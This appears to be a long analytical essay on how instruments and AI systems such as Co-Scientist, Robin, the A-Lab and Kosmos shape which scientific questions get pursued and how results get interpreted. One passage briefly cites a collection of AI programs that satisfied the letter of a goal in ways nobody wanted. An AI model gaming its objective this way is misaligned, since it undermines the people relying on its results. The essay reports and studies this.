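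So the instruments had detected the neglected genes, but people dropped them at some point between the experiment and the write-up. Richardson and colleagues could not tell exactly when or why. Of the 45 possible factors they tested, 33 were statistically related to whether a gene reached the title or abstract. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a laboratory could order a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that biologists use to put a gene into cells) for that gene. This fits the story of the biologist with the four-year contract, but Richardson and colleagues cautiously suggest that the plasmids may exist because many groups were already working on those genes.

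Researchers seem to have little reason to avoid neglected genes for fear that their work will be overlooked. Since 2001, papers about less popular genes have typically received more citations than papers about popular ones, though papers reporting large-scale experiments show no clear difference. These comparisons include only published work, however, so they don't account for the risk of spending two years on a gene without getting a publishable result.

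Researchers may have kept favoring well-studied genes even during the COVID-19 pandemic. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that genome-wide experiments identified human genes with a likely role in the disease, but that researchers had ignored those that were not well studied before the pandemic. The analysis was done before laboratories had much time for follow-up work, and it could not establish how important each gene was.

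### Does AI narrow the range of topics?

AI could have a similar effect if it makes questions easier to study wherever large data sets already exist. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model used titles and abstracts to identify about 311,000 papers (0.75 per cent) that used AI, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

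Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Scientists who adopted AI may already have been more ambitious or better funded. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they concede that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

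To measure the range of topics, they used another language model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, which act as coordinates. Papers on similar subjects end up close together. For a set of *n* papers at positions *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, they calculated the average position, *c*, and defined the set's *knowledge extent* as the distance from there to the most remote paper:

KE = max ‖*pᵢ* − *c*‖

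Hao and colleagues randomly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each field, calculated the extent of each set, and repeated this 1,000 times. The typical extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for the AI papers. It was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70 per cent of some 200 subfields.

This difference is modest. The 4.63 per cent is a reduction in a distance between coordinates, not in the number of topics scientists study. The measure depends on a single outlying paper in each sample, though a second measure, of how evenly papers spread over topics, pointed the same way. AI papers might look more alike than they are because their abstracts share phrases such as "neural network".

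The choice of comparison matters more, because any one family of methods probably covers a narrower range of topics than all the others together. Papers that use electron microscopes might also look narrow compared with all other papers. AI papers also made up less than one per cent of the total, so they could be narrow without science as a whole becoming narrower. The paper's claim that AI "shrinks" the range of topics is therefore stronger than its evidence.

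As evidence about the cause, the paper found that scientists used AI most on the topics with the most data, rather than on the most popular topics or those that funders gave priority. The biologist did the same when she chose genes with ready-made antibodies. Each scientist gains by working where data are plentiful, but as a result, questions about rare or poorly recorded events, such as how some natural phenomenon began, may get less attention.

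Hao and colleagues also counted how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. These citations were 22 per cent less common when the earlier work used AI. They think researchers are crowding around popular results without engaging with one another's work as much as researchers in a new field usually do.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* uses a different measure and reaches a more positive conclusion. It compares about 698,000 AI papers from 2004 to 2024 with 430,000 others on how unusual each paper is. A paper counts as combining ideas in a new way if it is in the top tenth of its field for citing journals that scientists rarely cite together. A paper counts as introducing a new concept if its title or abstract contains a phrase that no earlier paper used and at least one later paper reused.

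It also separates three ways of using AI. Foundational papers develop new AI methods, tool papers apply an existing model unchanged, and adaptation papers modify a model for a particular scientific problem. The table gives the increase in probability, in percentage points, over papers that do not use AI, after adjusting for differences such as field, year and number of authors.

| Use of AI | Unusual combination of sources | New phrase that others reuse |
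|---|---|---|
| Tool | 19.1 | 2.3 |
| Adaptation | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| Foundational | 10.3 | 7.3 |

Much of the figure of 19.1 may be automatic. Someone who uses an image-recognition program to count cells will cite both computer scientists and cell biologists, and so combine unusual journals, even if the question is routine. The paper acknowledges this. Tool papers have a small advantage in new phrases only after the statistical adjustment. Before it, they introduced fewer than papers without AI (17.9 per cent against 22.4 per cent). Adaptation papers did better both before and after the adjustment. The scientists who wrote them may be more inventive, but it is also plausible that changing a model to fit a problem makes scientists think harder about the problem.

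The two sets of results are compatible. A thousand scientists could each apply image recognition to a different disease, so that every paper combined unusual sources, while all of them worked on diseases for which hospitals already had plenty of scans.

Neither study provides much evidence about AI research agents. The methods Hao and colleagues found most often were earlier kinds of machine learning, such as networks that classify images. Their data end in March 2025, they call their analysis of the latest generative AI preliminary, and they could not detect AI use that a paper's title or abstract did not mention. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* likewise cannot identify researchers who ask a chatbot for ideas. It cites Qian and colleagues' 2026 analysis of NIH grant proposals, which gives more direct evidence about the choice of questions. Proposals written with the help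 of AI were more likely to win funding but differed less from earlier research.

### Questions that nobody could have asked before

Tools have also given scientists most of their questions, so their influence has not been all bad. Before Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria through his microscopes in the 1670s, no one could have asked which bacteria caused a disease. Radio astronomers found pulsars while looking for something else. Hao and colleagues agree, writing that major discoveries have mostly come from new views of nature. They want AI that helps scientists collect new kinds of data, whereas current systems mostly analyse existing data. *The Thrill of Surprise*, a University of Chicago page about the project, likewise calls for AI systems "tuned to surprise".

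Some AI may already be making neglected questions easier to study. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of nearly all human proteins, including those that no one has studied. A biologist curious about an obscure gene can now look up the likely shape of its protein in a minute, although the predictions are less reliable for some proteins than for others.

One instrument can also correct the bias of another. For about a century, microbiologists mainly studied bacteria that would grow on a dish, which limited the questions they could ask. They knew they were missing something, because they could count far more cells in soil or seawater under a microscope than ever grew into colonies. In 1985 James Staley and Allan Konopka named this mismatch the "great plate count anomaly". Around the same time, biologists began to read genetic sequences directly from such samples, without growing the microbes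 first, and found whole groups of previously unknown microbes.

### Steering and severing

A tool *steers* science if it changes which questions people pursue by making some of them easier to answer, more visible or better rewarded. It *severs* science from human purposes if what people want no longer affects which questions get pursued. Suppose that the effort scientists devote to a question depends on how much people value an answer and how difficult it is to get one. A new instrument changes the difficulty. If science were severed from human purposes, changes in what people value would no longer affect where that effort goes.

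By this test, tools have strongly influenced which genes biologists study, but a gene's medical importance still affects how much attention it gets. Stoeger and colleagues found six genes whose share of papers was rising quickly, and traced the rise to recent discoveries about their medical importance. They also discuss *TERT*, whose RNA is undetectable in most adult tissues. Genes like that usually get little attention, but biologists study *TERT* heavily despite the difficulty because its absence restrains the growth of cells, which makes it relevant to cancer.

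If one question costs a thousand times as much to answer as another, people's preferences may hardly affect which of them gets studied. Tools can also steer research toward the same questions for a long time without anyone wanting them to. Even the NIH grants intended for exploratory or innovative research showed the usual imbalance, with about 5 per cent of genes receiving half of the attention.

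When tools steered research toward some questions in the past, people could correct this because they could see what they were neglecting and had the means to study it. The Human Genome Project supplied a list of genes, so anyone could count the papers on each and find the gaps. Of the genes that had never been the main subject of a paper, 83 per cent already had some data that could help a biologist plan an experiment. The people who noticed the gaps also had laboratories, could apply for grants and knew how to do the work.

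Richardson and colleagues built a program that shows biologists which genes in their results other researchers have neglected. An early version drew the group's own attention to *Sfpq*, a gene that nobody had studied in connection with ageing. Other scientists had shown that cells need *Sfpq* to copy long genes, which suggested that long genes might become less active as animals age. The group published evidence for this in December 2022. The program had led them from a neglected gene to a real finding, although two other groups reported the same within about three months, so there were evidently other ways to reach it.

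Biologists would have studied the neglected genes years ago if seeing the gap and being able to fill it were enough. Stoeger and colleagues think that researchers who want to work on unknown genes also need stable, long-term funding. People can choose to provide that funding, but it helps only if scientists keep the skills to use it. Heidari and Mohseni use the term *capability retention* for a scientific community's ability to go on exercising its skills without depending wholly on a particular AI system. If biologists could study only the genes that an AI system would or could help with, they might see a gap and still be unable to fill it.

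AI may also make it harder to notice which questions are being neglected. Biologists could tell which genes they had neglected because they had a nearly complete list, but nobody has a list of all the hypotheses scientists could test. If an AI system suggests twenty hypotheses, scientists can judge whether those are worth pursuing but may have no way to tell which better ones it left out.

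## When AI proposes the hypotheses

Every program that suggests hypotheses leaves some out. The builders of the earliest programs could say which hypotheses were missing, because they had themselves written down the range of possibilities the programs could consider.

In 1965 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started work at Stanford University on DENDRAL, a program for identifying molecules. A chemist gave it a molecule's formula and its mass spectrum, which records the masses of the fragments the molecule breaks into inside an instrument. DENDRAL listed the possible structures for that formula. Four carbon atoms, ten hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, for example, can join up in seven ways. The program dropped any structures that conflicted with obvious features of the spectrum, used chemists' rules to predict how each of the others would break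 up, and ranked them by how well the predictions matched the fragments. Larger molecules had much longer lists (20 carbon atoms and 42 hydrogen atoms can join up in 366,319 ways), but chemists knew what kinds of structure a list could contain.

The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King and colleagues described in *The Automation of Science* (2009), both proposed hypotheses and tested them in experiments. Biologists knew that yeast carried out certain chemical reactions but did not know which genes coded for the enzymes responsible. Adam looked up genes for the same enzymes in other organisms, searched yeast for similar genes, and formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. To test a hypothesis, its robots grew yeast that lacked the suspected gene, added substances related to the reaction, and measured whether the yeast grew differently from ordinary yeast.

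The results supported 12 hypotheses for which Adam had no earlier evidence. But King and colleagues searched the older literature and found that biologists had already published strong evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated the enzymes in those six as unexplained because its database was incomplete.

People had fixed the kind of answer Adam could give before it started. It could pick the wrong gene, but it could not suggest that the growth test was misleading or that another question about yeast mattered more. Both programs therefore fit the argument from instruments well.

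### How Google's AI co-scientist makes its list

Google presented its AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, in February 2025. Nobody listed in advance the hypotheses it can propose. It consists of several language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which do different parts of the job. The version described in *Nature* in May 2026 used Google's Gemini 2.0, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

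A researcher first describes a goal in ordinary language, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a certain leukaemia. She can add constraints, for instance that her laboratory must be able to test the idea on cells. Some of the models then search the literature and write hypotheses, partly by simulating a discussion among experts. Others check the hypotheses for factual errors and look for earlier papers that proposed them.

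The hypotheses then enter a tournament, which Clinical Laboratory International (2026) describes as loosely modelled on debate between peers. In each match, a model compares two hypotheses and picks a winner. If both are promising, it first simulates a debate about their merits. The developers supplied general criteria, such as novelty, plausibility and testability, and the researcher can add her own.

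Each result changes the two hypotheses' Elo ratings, a kind of score that chess federations use for players. If a hypothesis has a rating *d* points below its rival's, its expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A hypothesis that starts at 1,200 and meets one rated 1,400 therefore has a 24 per cent chance of winning. If it wins, its rating rises by a fixed number multiplied by 76 per cent, the chance it had of losing. Chess federations often set the fixed number at 32, which would add about 24 points here and take the same amount from the loser.

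Between rounds, the system writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the good ones. These enter the tournament alongside the originals, so a bad revision cannot replace the original. Another model summarises recurring criticisms, and the system adds the summary to its instructions for the next round. The researcher can contribute her own ideas during the process. At the end, she gets a ranked list with reasons and decides which hypotheses, if any, to test.

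Co-Scientist's Elo rating records how often a language model preferred an idea to its rivals. DENDRAL's ranking depended on a match with measured fragments, and Adam's conclusions depended on how yeast grew. Co-Scientist ranks ideas before any experiment, so its ranking is useful only if the model's preferences reliably predict which ideas will prove true or valuable.

### What Co-Scientist and Robin found

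In one test, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Specialists reviewed the suggestions and chose some to try in the laboratory, where several slowed the growth of cancer cells. In a second test, researchers wanted new ways to treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist listed possible drug targets. Drugs aimed at targets from the list reduced scarring in human organoids, small clumps of tissue grown to imitate an organ.

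These results are promising but early. As Nature Asia notes, the leukaemia suggestions would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical tests, where many drug candidates fail.

Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, appeared in the same week's *Nature*. Its developers tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, suggested a process in retinal cells that a drug might improve, and proposed candidate drugs. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and used the results to make its next suggestions. One was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma and which nobody had proposed for this disease.

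The two systems leave people in charge of the goal and the final choice, but they differ from the older programs in between:

| System | Who sets the goal | What it searches | How it ranks ideas | Who makes the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL | A chemist with an unknown molecule | Structures that fit the formula and chemists' rules | Match between predicted and measured fragments | The chemist |
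| Adam | King and colleagues | Yeast genes similar to known genes for an enzyme | Effect of removing the gene on growth | Adam chooses experiments; people check the main findings |
| Co-Scientist | A researcher, in ordinary language | Anything its models can write that fits the goal | A language model's verdicts in a tournament | The researcher |
| Robin | Researchers, who name a disease | Mechanisms and drugs that its models propose from the literature | A language model's comparisons of pairs | The researchers |

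People chose the disease for Robin to work on, but the system suggested what to target. Throughout the earlier automation of drug research, people had decided what to target themselves. They could still reject Robin's suggestion.

### Where an idea came from

Co-Scientist's most famous test concerned a question that biologists had already answered. Phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, carry their DNA in a shell and use a tail to attach to a bacterium. Certain stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, can make shells but not tails, yet they are found in many species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had discovered that cf-PICIs take tails from different phages, which lets them enter different species.

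The team had not published its finding, so it could not have been in Co-Scientist's training data. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system received only the team's research question, introduction and list of references. Two days later it produced a ranked list of hypotheses. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that the top hypothesis matched the team's finding, and that some of the next four opened new lines of research in the team's laboratories.

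The biologists spent much of their ten years testing their idea with experiments, whereas Co-Scientist did no experiments in its two days. It could also use their 2023 paper, which showed that these stretches of DNA (cf-PICIs) take tails from phages. The biologists believed then that this happened only inside a cell that the phage had also infected, but they later found that cf-PICIs could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist therefore had less to work out than the common comparison, "ten years in two days", implies. It may even have succeeded because it did not share the biologists' assumption, which would be an advantage in a source of ideas.

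The biologists also supplied a question they already knew was a good one. José Penadés, who co-led the experiments, explains in Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they deliberately gave the system questions they had already explored. This was a fair test of whether the system could find an answer, but not of whether it would have picked this question from the thousands a microbiologist might ask. Maria Liakata, a specialist in language processing, told Horizons she was not surprised that AI could combine existing information into something new, but called the study "more of a showcase paper".

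At Imperial, everyone at least knew what the system had received. A dispute in September 2026 was harder to judge. Anthropic said that its AI system Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A group in Copenhagen says that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *The New York Times* in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

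Both statements could be true. If the group's findings included the central idea, Claude may have done little more than restate it. If they consisted of puzzling observations, Claude may have supplied the explanation. The best test would be to give the same model everything except the group's findings, run it many times, and see whether it reached the same idea. Outsiders can rarely run this test, because they cannot inspect everything a model learned in training or received from users.

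If the Copenhagen group's account is right, people chose the question and did years of necessary work, and what looked like a machine's discovery depended heavily on them. A sceptic could welcome that, but implicit influence works only if those in charge know they need people. A funder who believed Claude had made the discovery alone might see less reason to pay the next group for four years of work.

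### What scientists made of the ideas

Success stories cannot show how good AI systems usually are at proposing hypotheses, because people rarely publicize the dull ones. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of scientists to judge ideas about their own work.

The team began with 121,640 preprints (papers that authors post before formal publication) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle, background and hypotheses. The team removed cases where the background revealed the answer, then asked 26 models to propose hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Authors who took part received five of these, chosen to differ from one another, and rated how novel each was, how feasible it was to test, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they would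 be to adopt it.

About one scientist for every 18 preprints took part, 6,749 in total. They were similar to those who did not reply in age, output, citations and earlier use of AI. On average, they gave the ideas middling marks in every field, with the lowest in social science. They did not rate their own hypotheses, so we cannot tell from the study whether people's ideas would have scored higher.

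The scientists cared most about whether an idea was likely to be true. When a scientist rated one idea a point higher than another for probability, they were 0.31 points more willing to adopt it, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own hypotheses, even though they considered those ideas less novel. More senior scientists were less willing to adopt the ideas but did not judge their quality more harshly.

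These preferences make it less certain that leaving the final choice to humans will protect science. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked so odd that some players thought its operator had made a mistake, but the move helped it win. Other programs proposed physics experiments that experts first dismissed as impossible and later carried out. If scientists mostly approve ideas they might have thought of themselves, they will reject some of the ideas that make such a system most worth using. But the paper also describes many programs that satisfied the letter of a goal in ways nobody wanted, so it would be reckless to approve an idea just because it is surprising.

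Bao and colleagues also tested whether language models could judge ideas in place of the scientists. When a model scored ideas one at a time, the correlation between its scores and the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35 on any measure. It tended to give everything a fairly good mark. Models did better when they compared two ideas directly, as they do in Co-Scientist's tournament. The best model agreed with the scientists' preferences on 59 to 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. But its answers were unstable when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning.

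For comparison, the team found that reviewers at academic conferences agreed with each other on 61 per cent of pairs. This suggests that scientists' agreement about quality is a rather low standard for a model to meet, but it does not show that the best model was as good as a reviewer, because the reviewers were judging finished papers rather than short hypotheses.

The study used models from 2025 or earlier, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, and newer ones may propose and judge ideas better. The title also overstates one finding. Ordinary chat models produced similar ideas to one another, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced more varied ones. The team could not firmly conclude whether people's ideas were more varied than those of the reasoning models.

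### Ideas that say nothing is happening

The study's clearest difference between people and models was how often they proposed null hypotheses, which state that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. People rarely proposed them, and all 26 models, including the two that could search the web, did so even less often.

Suppose hospital records show that patients who take a certain vitamin recover sooner. A language model might offer five ways the vitamin could help. A cautious doctor might suggest that it does nothing, and that patients who are already healthier are more likely to take it. The model could probably explain that possibility well if the doctor raised it, so a model that "rarely says no" may still be able to recognise a bad idea. But it seldom proposes the absence of an effect as a hypothesis to investigate.

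Bao and colleagues think this comes from what models are trained on. Scientists tend to publish positive findings and leave failed experiments in notebooks, so the literature used for training contains too few negative results. The developers of Co-Scientist and Robin both want better access to negative results, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

The comparison has a weakness, however. The human hypotheses came from completed papers, and some authors probably settled on the wording after seeing their data. A biologist who found no effect could write a null hypothesis she would not have thought of beforehand. The models had no data to guide them. It is also unknown what share of null hypotheses would be right.

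The missing ideas could still matter a great deal. The trial of the cholesterol drug evacetrapib was valuable because it found no benefit. A research programme that took all its questions from a list of promising mechanisms might never have tested whether the whole approach was wrong.

Bao and colleagues also looked at nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts that reported only positive findings had been falling, but began to rise after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They attribute the reversal to language models. The timing is consistent with this, but other things changed in those years, and a chatbot editing an abstract could remove a sentence about a negative result without affecting the research itself.

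### A screen over ideas

A sceptic can describe Co-Scientist as high-throughput screening with hypotheses in place of chemicals. Scientists choose a disease, a machine goes through far more candidates than a person could, and the scientists retest its best hits. Most of the hits may be poor, but laboratories learned to deal with the same problem in chemical screens. On this view, producing hypotheses is just another task for machines to take over, and the scientist who sets the goal still chooses the question.

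The critic answers that people specify a screen's candidates and its standard beforehand. Chemists know which compounds are in the library because they made or bought them. They also decide what reading counts as a hit and can say why a particular compound passed. Co-Scientist generates its own candidates, and a language model ranks them. The developers' criteria do not change this much, because the standard depends mostly on how someone applies them. Two scientists could agree that an idea should be "plausible" and "novel" and still disagree about nearly every idea on the list.

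AXOL1TL, the anomaly trigger at CMS, is a fair precedent for using a learned standard, since it already selects which events to keep by a rule that nobody wrote. But physicists can state in one line of algebra what its score measures, and nobody can do the same for a language model's rating of one hypothesis as more plausible than another.

The checks are also less independent than in a good screen, where chemists test the hits with a different kind of assay. In Co-Scientist, versions of the same model write the hypotheses, criticise them and judge the tournament. They may share a mistake, as the laboratories that saw mesosomes did. Bao and colleagues warn that agreement between AI judges and AI authors may reflect shared assumptions.

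Experiments provide the independent check that the tournament lacks. A false hypothesis that every judge rated highly can still fail in cancer cells, because the cells' response doesn't depend on a language model's tendencies. But experiments test only the ideas that people select, so they would not reveal whether the tournament had eliminated a good idea in its first round.

Krenn and Champion call for safeguards against such blind spots, which they define as areas of possible research that a machine never explores because of its design or a badly chosen objective. A developer could instead train the judge on scientists' preferences. Bao and colleagues did this with a smaller model, which then predicted biologists' choices on 62 to 69 per cent of pairs, depending on the measure. The standard would then come from people, but it would reflect their taste at one moment, and scientists change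 their minds about what is interesting as a field develops. Scientists may also be unable to check whether the model has learned the right thing. Krenn's group has more than 4,000 ratings of AI-generated ideas from over 100 leaders of research groups, and still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting.

### Picking from ten ideas out of 10,000

Suppose a scientist asks for hypotheses about a disease, and a system writes 10,000, ranks them, and shows her the top ten. She freely chooses one to study, but from only 0.1 per cent of the ideas. Narrowing 10,000 ideas to one takes about 13.3 halvings. The system did ten of these and she did 3.3, so about three-quarters of the narrowing happened before she saw any of the ideas.

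She can keep control even when the fraction is small. The trigger at CMS keeps only about one event in ten thousand, and physicists still run the search. Her control depends more on how closely the ranking follows what she would have wanted. We can measure this with ρ, the correlation from the calculation for drug screens, by using her considered judgement as the outcome instead of benefit to patients. Suppose ρ is 0.35, the highest correlation that Bao and colleagues found for a language model that scored ideas one at a time. If scores and quality follow bell curves, they would agree on which idea is better in about 61 per cent of pairs, which also fits the best result for direct comparisons.

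On these assumptions, the ten ideas on her list will score an average of 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. Their average quality will be 0.35 × 3.37, or 1.18, standard deviations above the pool's mean, which is better than about 88 per cent of the pool. But each of the ten best ideas in the pool has only about a 2 per cent chance of being on the list, and there is roughly an 80 per cent chance that the list contains none of them.

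A tournament with many matches could do better if the judge's mistakes were random, because they would partly cancel out. Extra matches would not correct a mistake the judge makes every time, such as undervaluing null hypotheses.

The sceptic can reply that without the system, the scientist might have thought of twenty ideas, and nobody would say she had failed to choose her question because she never considered the other 9,980. If she adds the machine's ten ideas to her own twenty, she has more choice than before. This seems right, as long as she still comes up with her own twenty. If she stops because using the machine's list is quicker, its ten ideas replace hers instead of adding to them.

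### When approval counts as choosing

Choosing a question is different from listing its possible answers. A doctor who asks which existing drug might slow a particular leukaemia has already chosen the question. A list of ten drugs gives her ten candidate answers, and she gives up little by having a system write it. If she instead asks the system to find something worth studying about leukaemia, each item on the list is a different question, and most of the choice has moved to whatever wrote and ranked them. The same software can do both jobs, so we can't tell who chose the question just by knowing which system was used. Krenn and Champion expect people to remain "strategic leaders" who set grand directions and divide up resources, but broader directions leave more of the choice of questions to the machine.

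People can also lose control of a choice while keeping the right to refuse. In 1978 the political scientists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed votes in which an official proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. Suppose a typical voter wants to spend 100, and rejection would mean a budget of 60. If she is equally unhappy with 60 and 140, she will accept anything between them, so an official who likes spending can get nearly 140. A scientist whose only alternative to an AI's list of hypotheses is to start from nothing is in a similar position. A consistent bias in the AI's ranking would have the same effect as the official's preference for spending, even if the AI had no preferences.

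Tools have cut science off from human purposes if a change in what people value would no longer change what gets studied. We can apply the same test to a single list of hypotheses proposed by AI. Suppose one scientist wants a cheap treatment for poor countries and another wants to understand how a disease begins. Each scientist's approval of a hypothesis is a real choice of question if she can state her aim, get a different list because of it, and reject the whole list without a serious setback. If both receive ten variations on the same popular mechanism, it hardly matters which of them is choosing. A scientist may therefore have more control with five varied hypotheses than with fifty similar ones.

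If a scientist nearly always approves the first hypothesis on the AI's list, her laboratory could replace her with a rule that does the same, and its research would barely change. She could fall into this habit gradually and for good reasons, since reading ten proposals properly takes days and the top one may usually be fine. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the search for ideas as a bottleneck, and made Co-Scientist available to individual researchers in May 2026. If ideas become plentiful, human evaluation is likely to become the bottleneck, and laboratories will be tempted to speed that up as well.

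Some simple precautions would help. A laboratory could keep every rejected hypothesis, as Rubin Observatory keeps its images, and have scientists read a random sample. The best ideas are rare, so the sample would probably miss them, just as CMS's random events are unlikely to include a rare particle. But it could show that the judge was rejecting a whole type of idea, such as null hypotheses. Scientists could also write down their own ideas before they open the list, so that they have something to compare it with. This would work only if they still had enough practice at coming up with hypotheses themselves.

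## When AI interprets the results

After a scientist tests a hypothesis she chose from an AI system's list, she needs to know what the readings mean. Scientists have to interpret a Geiger counter's readings themselves, and the same was true of nearly all the other machines they used before AI. AI systems can now interpret readings too. This step is risky because the same correct readings can often support two different claims.

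### One pattern, two crystals

Chemists often identify a solid by X-ray diffraction. They grind it into powder, shine X-rays at it and measure the intensity of the scattered rays at each angle. Regular layers of atoms produce sharp peaks at particular angles, so the pattern gives clues to how the atoms are arranged.

An alloy of equal parts iron and cobalt can have two structures. In both, atoms sit at the corners and centres of a stack of tiny cubes. In the ordered structure, iron takes all the corners and cobalt all the centres. In the disordered one, the two metals occupy these positions at random. Both structures produce the same main peaks, but the ordered one also produces some extra peaks. If iron and cobalt atoms scatter the rays with strengths *f*₁ and *f*₂, the extra peaks have roughly this strength relative to the main ones:

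((*f*₁ − *f*₂) / (*f*₁ + *f*₂))²

X-rays scatter off electrons, and iron and cobalt atoms have almost the same number, 26 and 27. An ordered iron-cobalt alloy produces extra diffraction peaks, but with X-rays these are only (1/53)², or about 0.04 per cent, as strong as the main peaks. Peaks that faint usually disappear into the background noise. If a chemist sees only the main peaks, her data fit both an ordered and a disordered alloy. She can find out which it is with a beam of neutrons, which scatter off atomic nuclei. The neutron scattering strengths are about 9.45 for iron and 2.49 for cobalt, so an ordered alloy's extra peaks would be about 34 per cent as strong as the main ones.

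The chemist can't interpret the X-ray pattern correctly from the pattern alone. She has to think of both structures, know that X-rays barely distinguish between them, and choose a measurement that can tell them apart.

### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, ran into a similar problem. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) describes the lab's attempt to make 58 compounds that calculations had predicted would be stable. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, robots mixed and heated the powders, and machine-learning models interpreted the diffraction pattern of each product. If the target seemed to make up less than half of the product, the software tried another recipe. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

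Other chemists soon questioned the claim. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined each product and concluded that none was new. Some of the automated fits matched the data badly. In many other cases, the predicted compound had each metal in its own position, but the pattern fit a known compound with the metals randomly sharing positions at least as well.

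The A-Lab's software confirmed its readings by *Rietveld refinement*, which starts from a proposed structure and adjusts it until the calculated pattern resembles the measured one. This finds the best version of the proposed structure, but it does not show that a different structure would fit better unless someone tries that one too. The predictions' main weakness was that the calculations behind them considered only ordered structures, because disorder takes a lot of computation to model. The check had the same weakness because the software took its expected patterns for the targets from those calculations.

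Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. *Nature* later corrected the paper. The correction changed "novel" materials in the title to "inorganic" materials, and the count to 36 compounds out of 57 targets.

People were able to catch the mistake because the team had published the patterns and other chemists knew how to read them. Nothing inside the A-Lab would have corrected it, since a false success ended the search for a better recipe. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, lists the build-up of such errors in automated loops among the main risks of AI-driven science.

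### Good analysis and weak conclusions

The A-Lab's models were small, specialised networks, and more general systems have since become much better at analysing data. Mitchener and colleagues' *Kosmos* (2025) describes an AI research agent that takes a dataset and a broad aim and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code before writing a report.

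Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. They judged 85.5 per cent of the statements about data analysis to be accurate, 82.1 per cent of those about the literature, and only 57.9 per cent of those that combined the evidence into an interpretation. These percentages fit 47 out of 55, 23 out of 28 and 11 out of 19. With just 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be between about 36 and 77 per cent, but the gap is probably real. Kosmos links each statement to code or a paper, so an analysis is easy to check by running the code again, but nobody can check in the same way whether a result means what the report claims.

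In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the kind of data a model was built to handle. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and separate computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

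The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The second paper's main fault was a bad inference. The agent had tried a few signals inside the model to detect a change in the data, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signals existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The experiments could equally have failed because the agent hadn't tried the right signals.

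An AI reviewer inside the experiment had also objected that six hand-designed statistics could not establish a general absence. The agent treated this as one complaint among many and added caveats instead of changing its approach. In about fifteen rounds of self-review, the AI reviewer never recommended accepting a paper. Kirgis and colleagues note that this may not mean much, because the reviewer might have rejected good papers too.

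The agents were also hasty. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and both finished with over half their model budget unspent. Bao and colleagues found that language models rarely propose that nothing is happening, but these agents quickly accepted that conclusion after a few experiments failed. They did not hide experiments or misrepresent data, so a laboratory that checked only for honesty would have found little wrong.

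Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question, but that would hardly explain complaints about basic problems such as tiny, hand-picked datasets and conclusions that did not follow.

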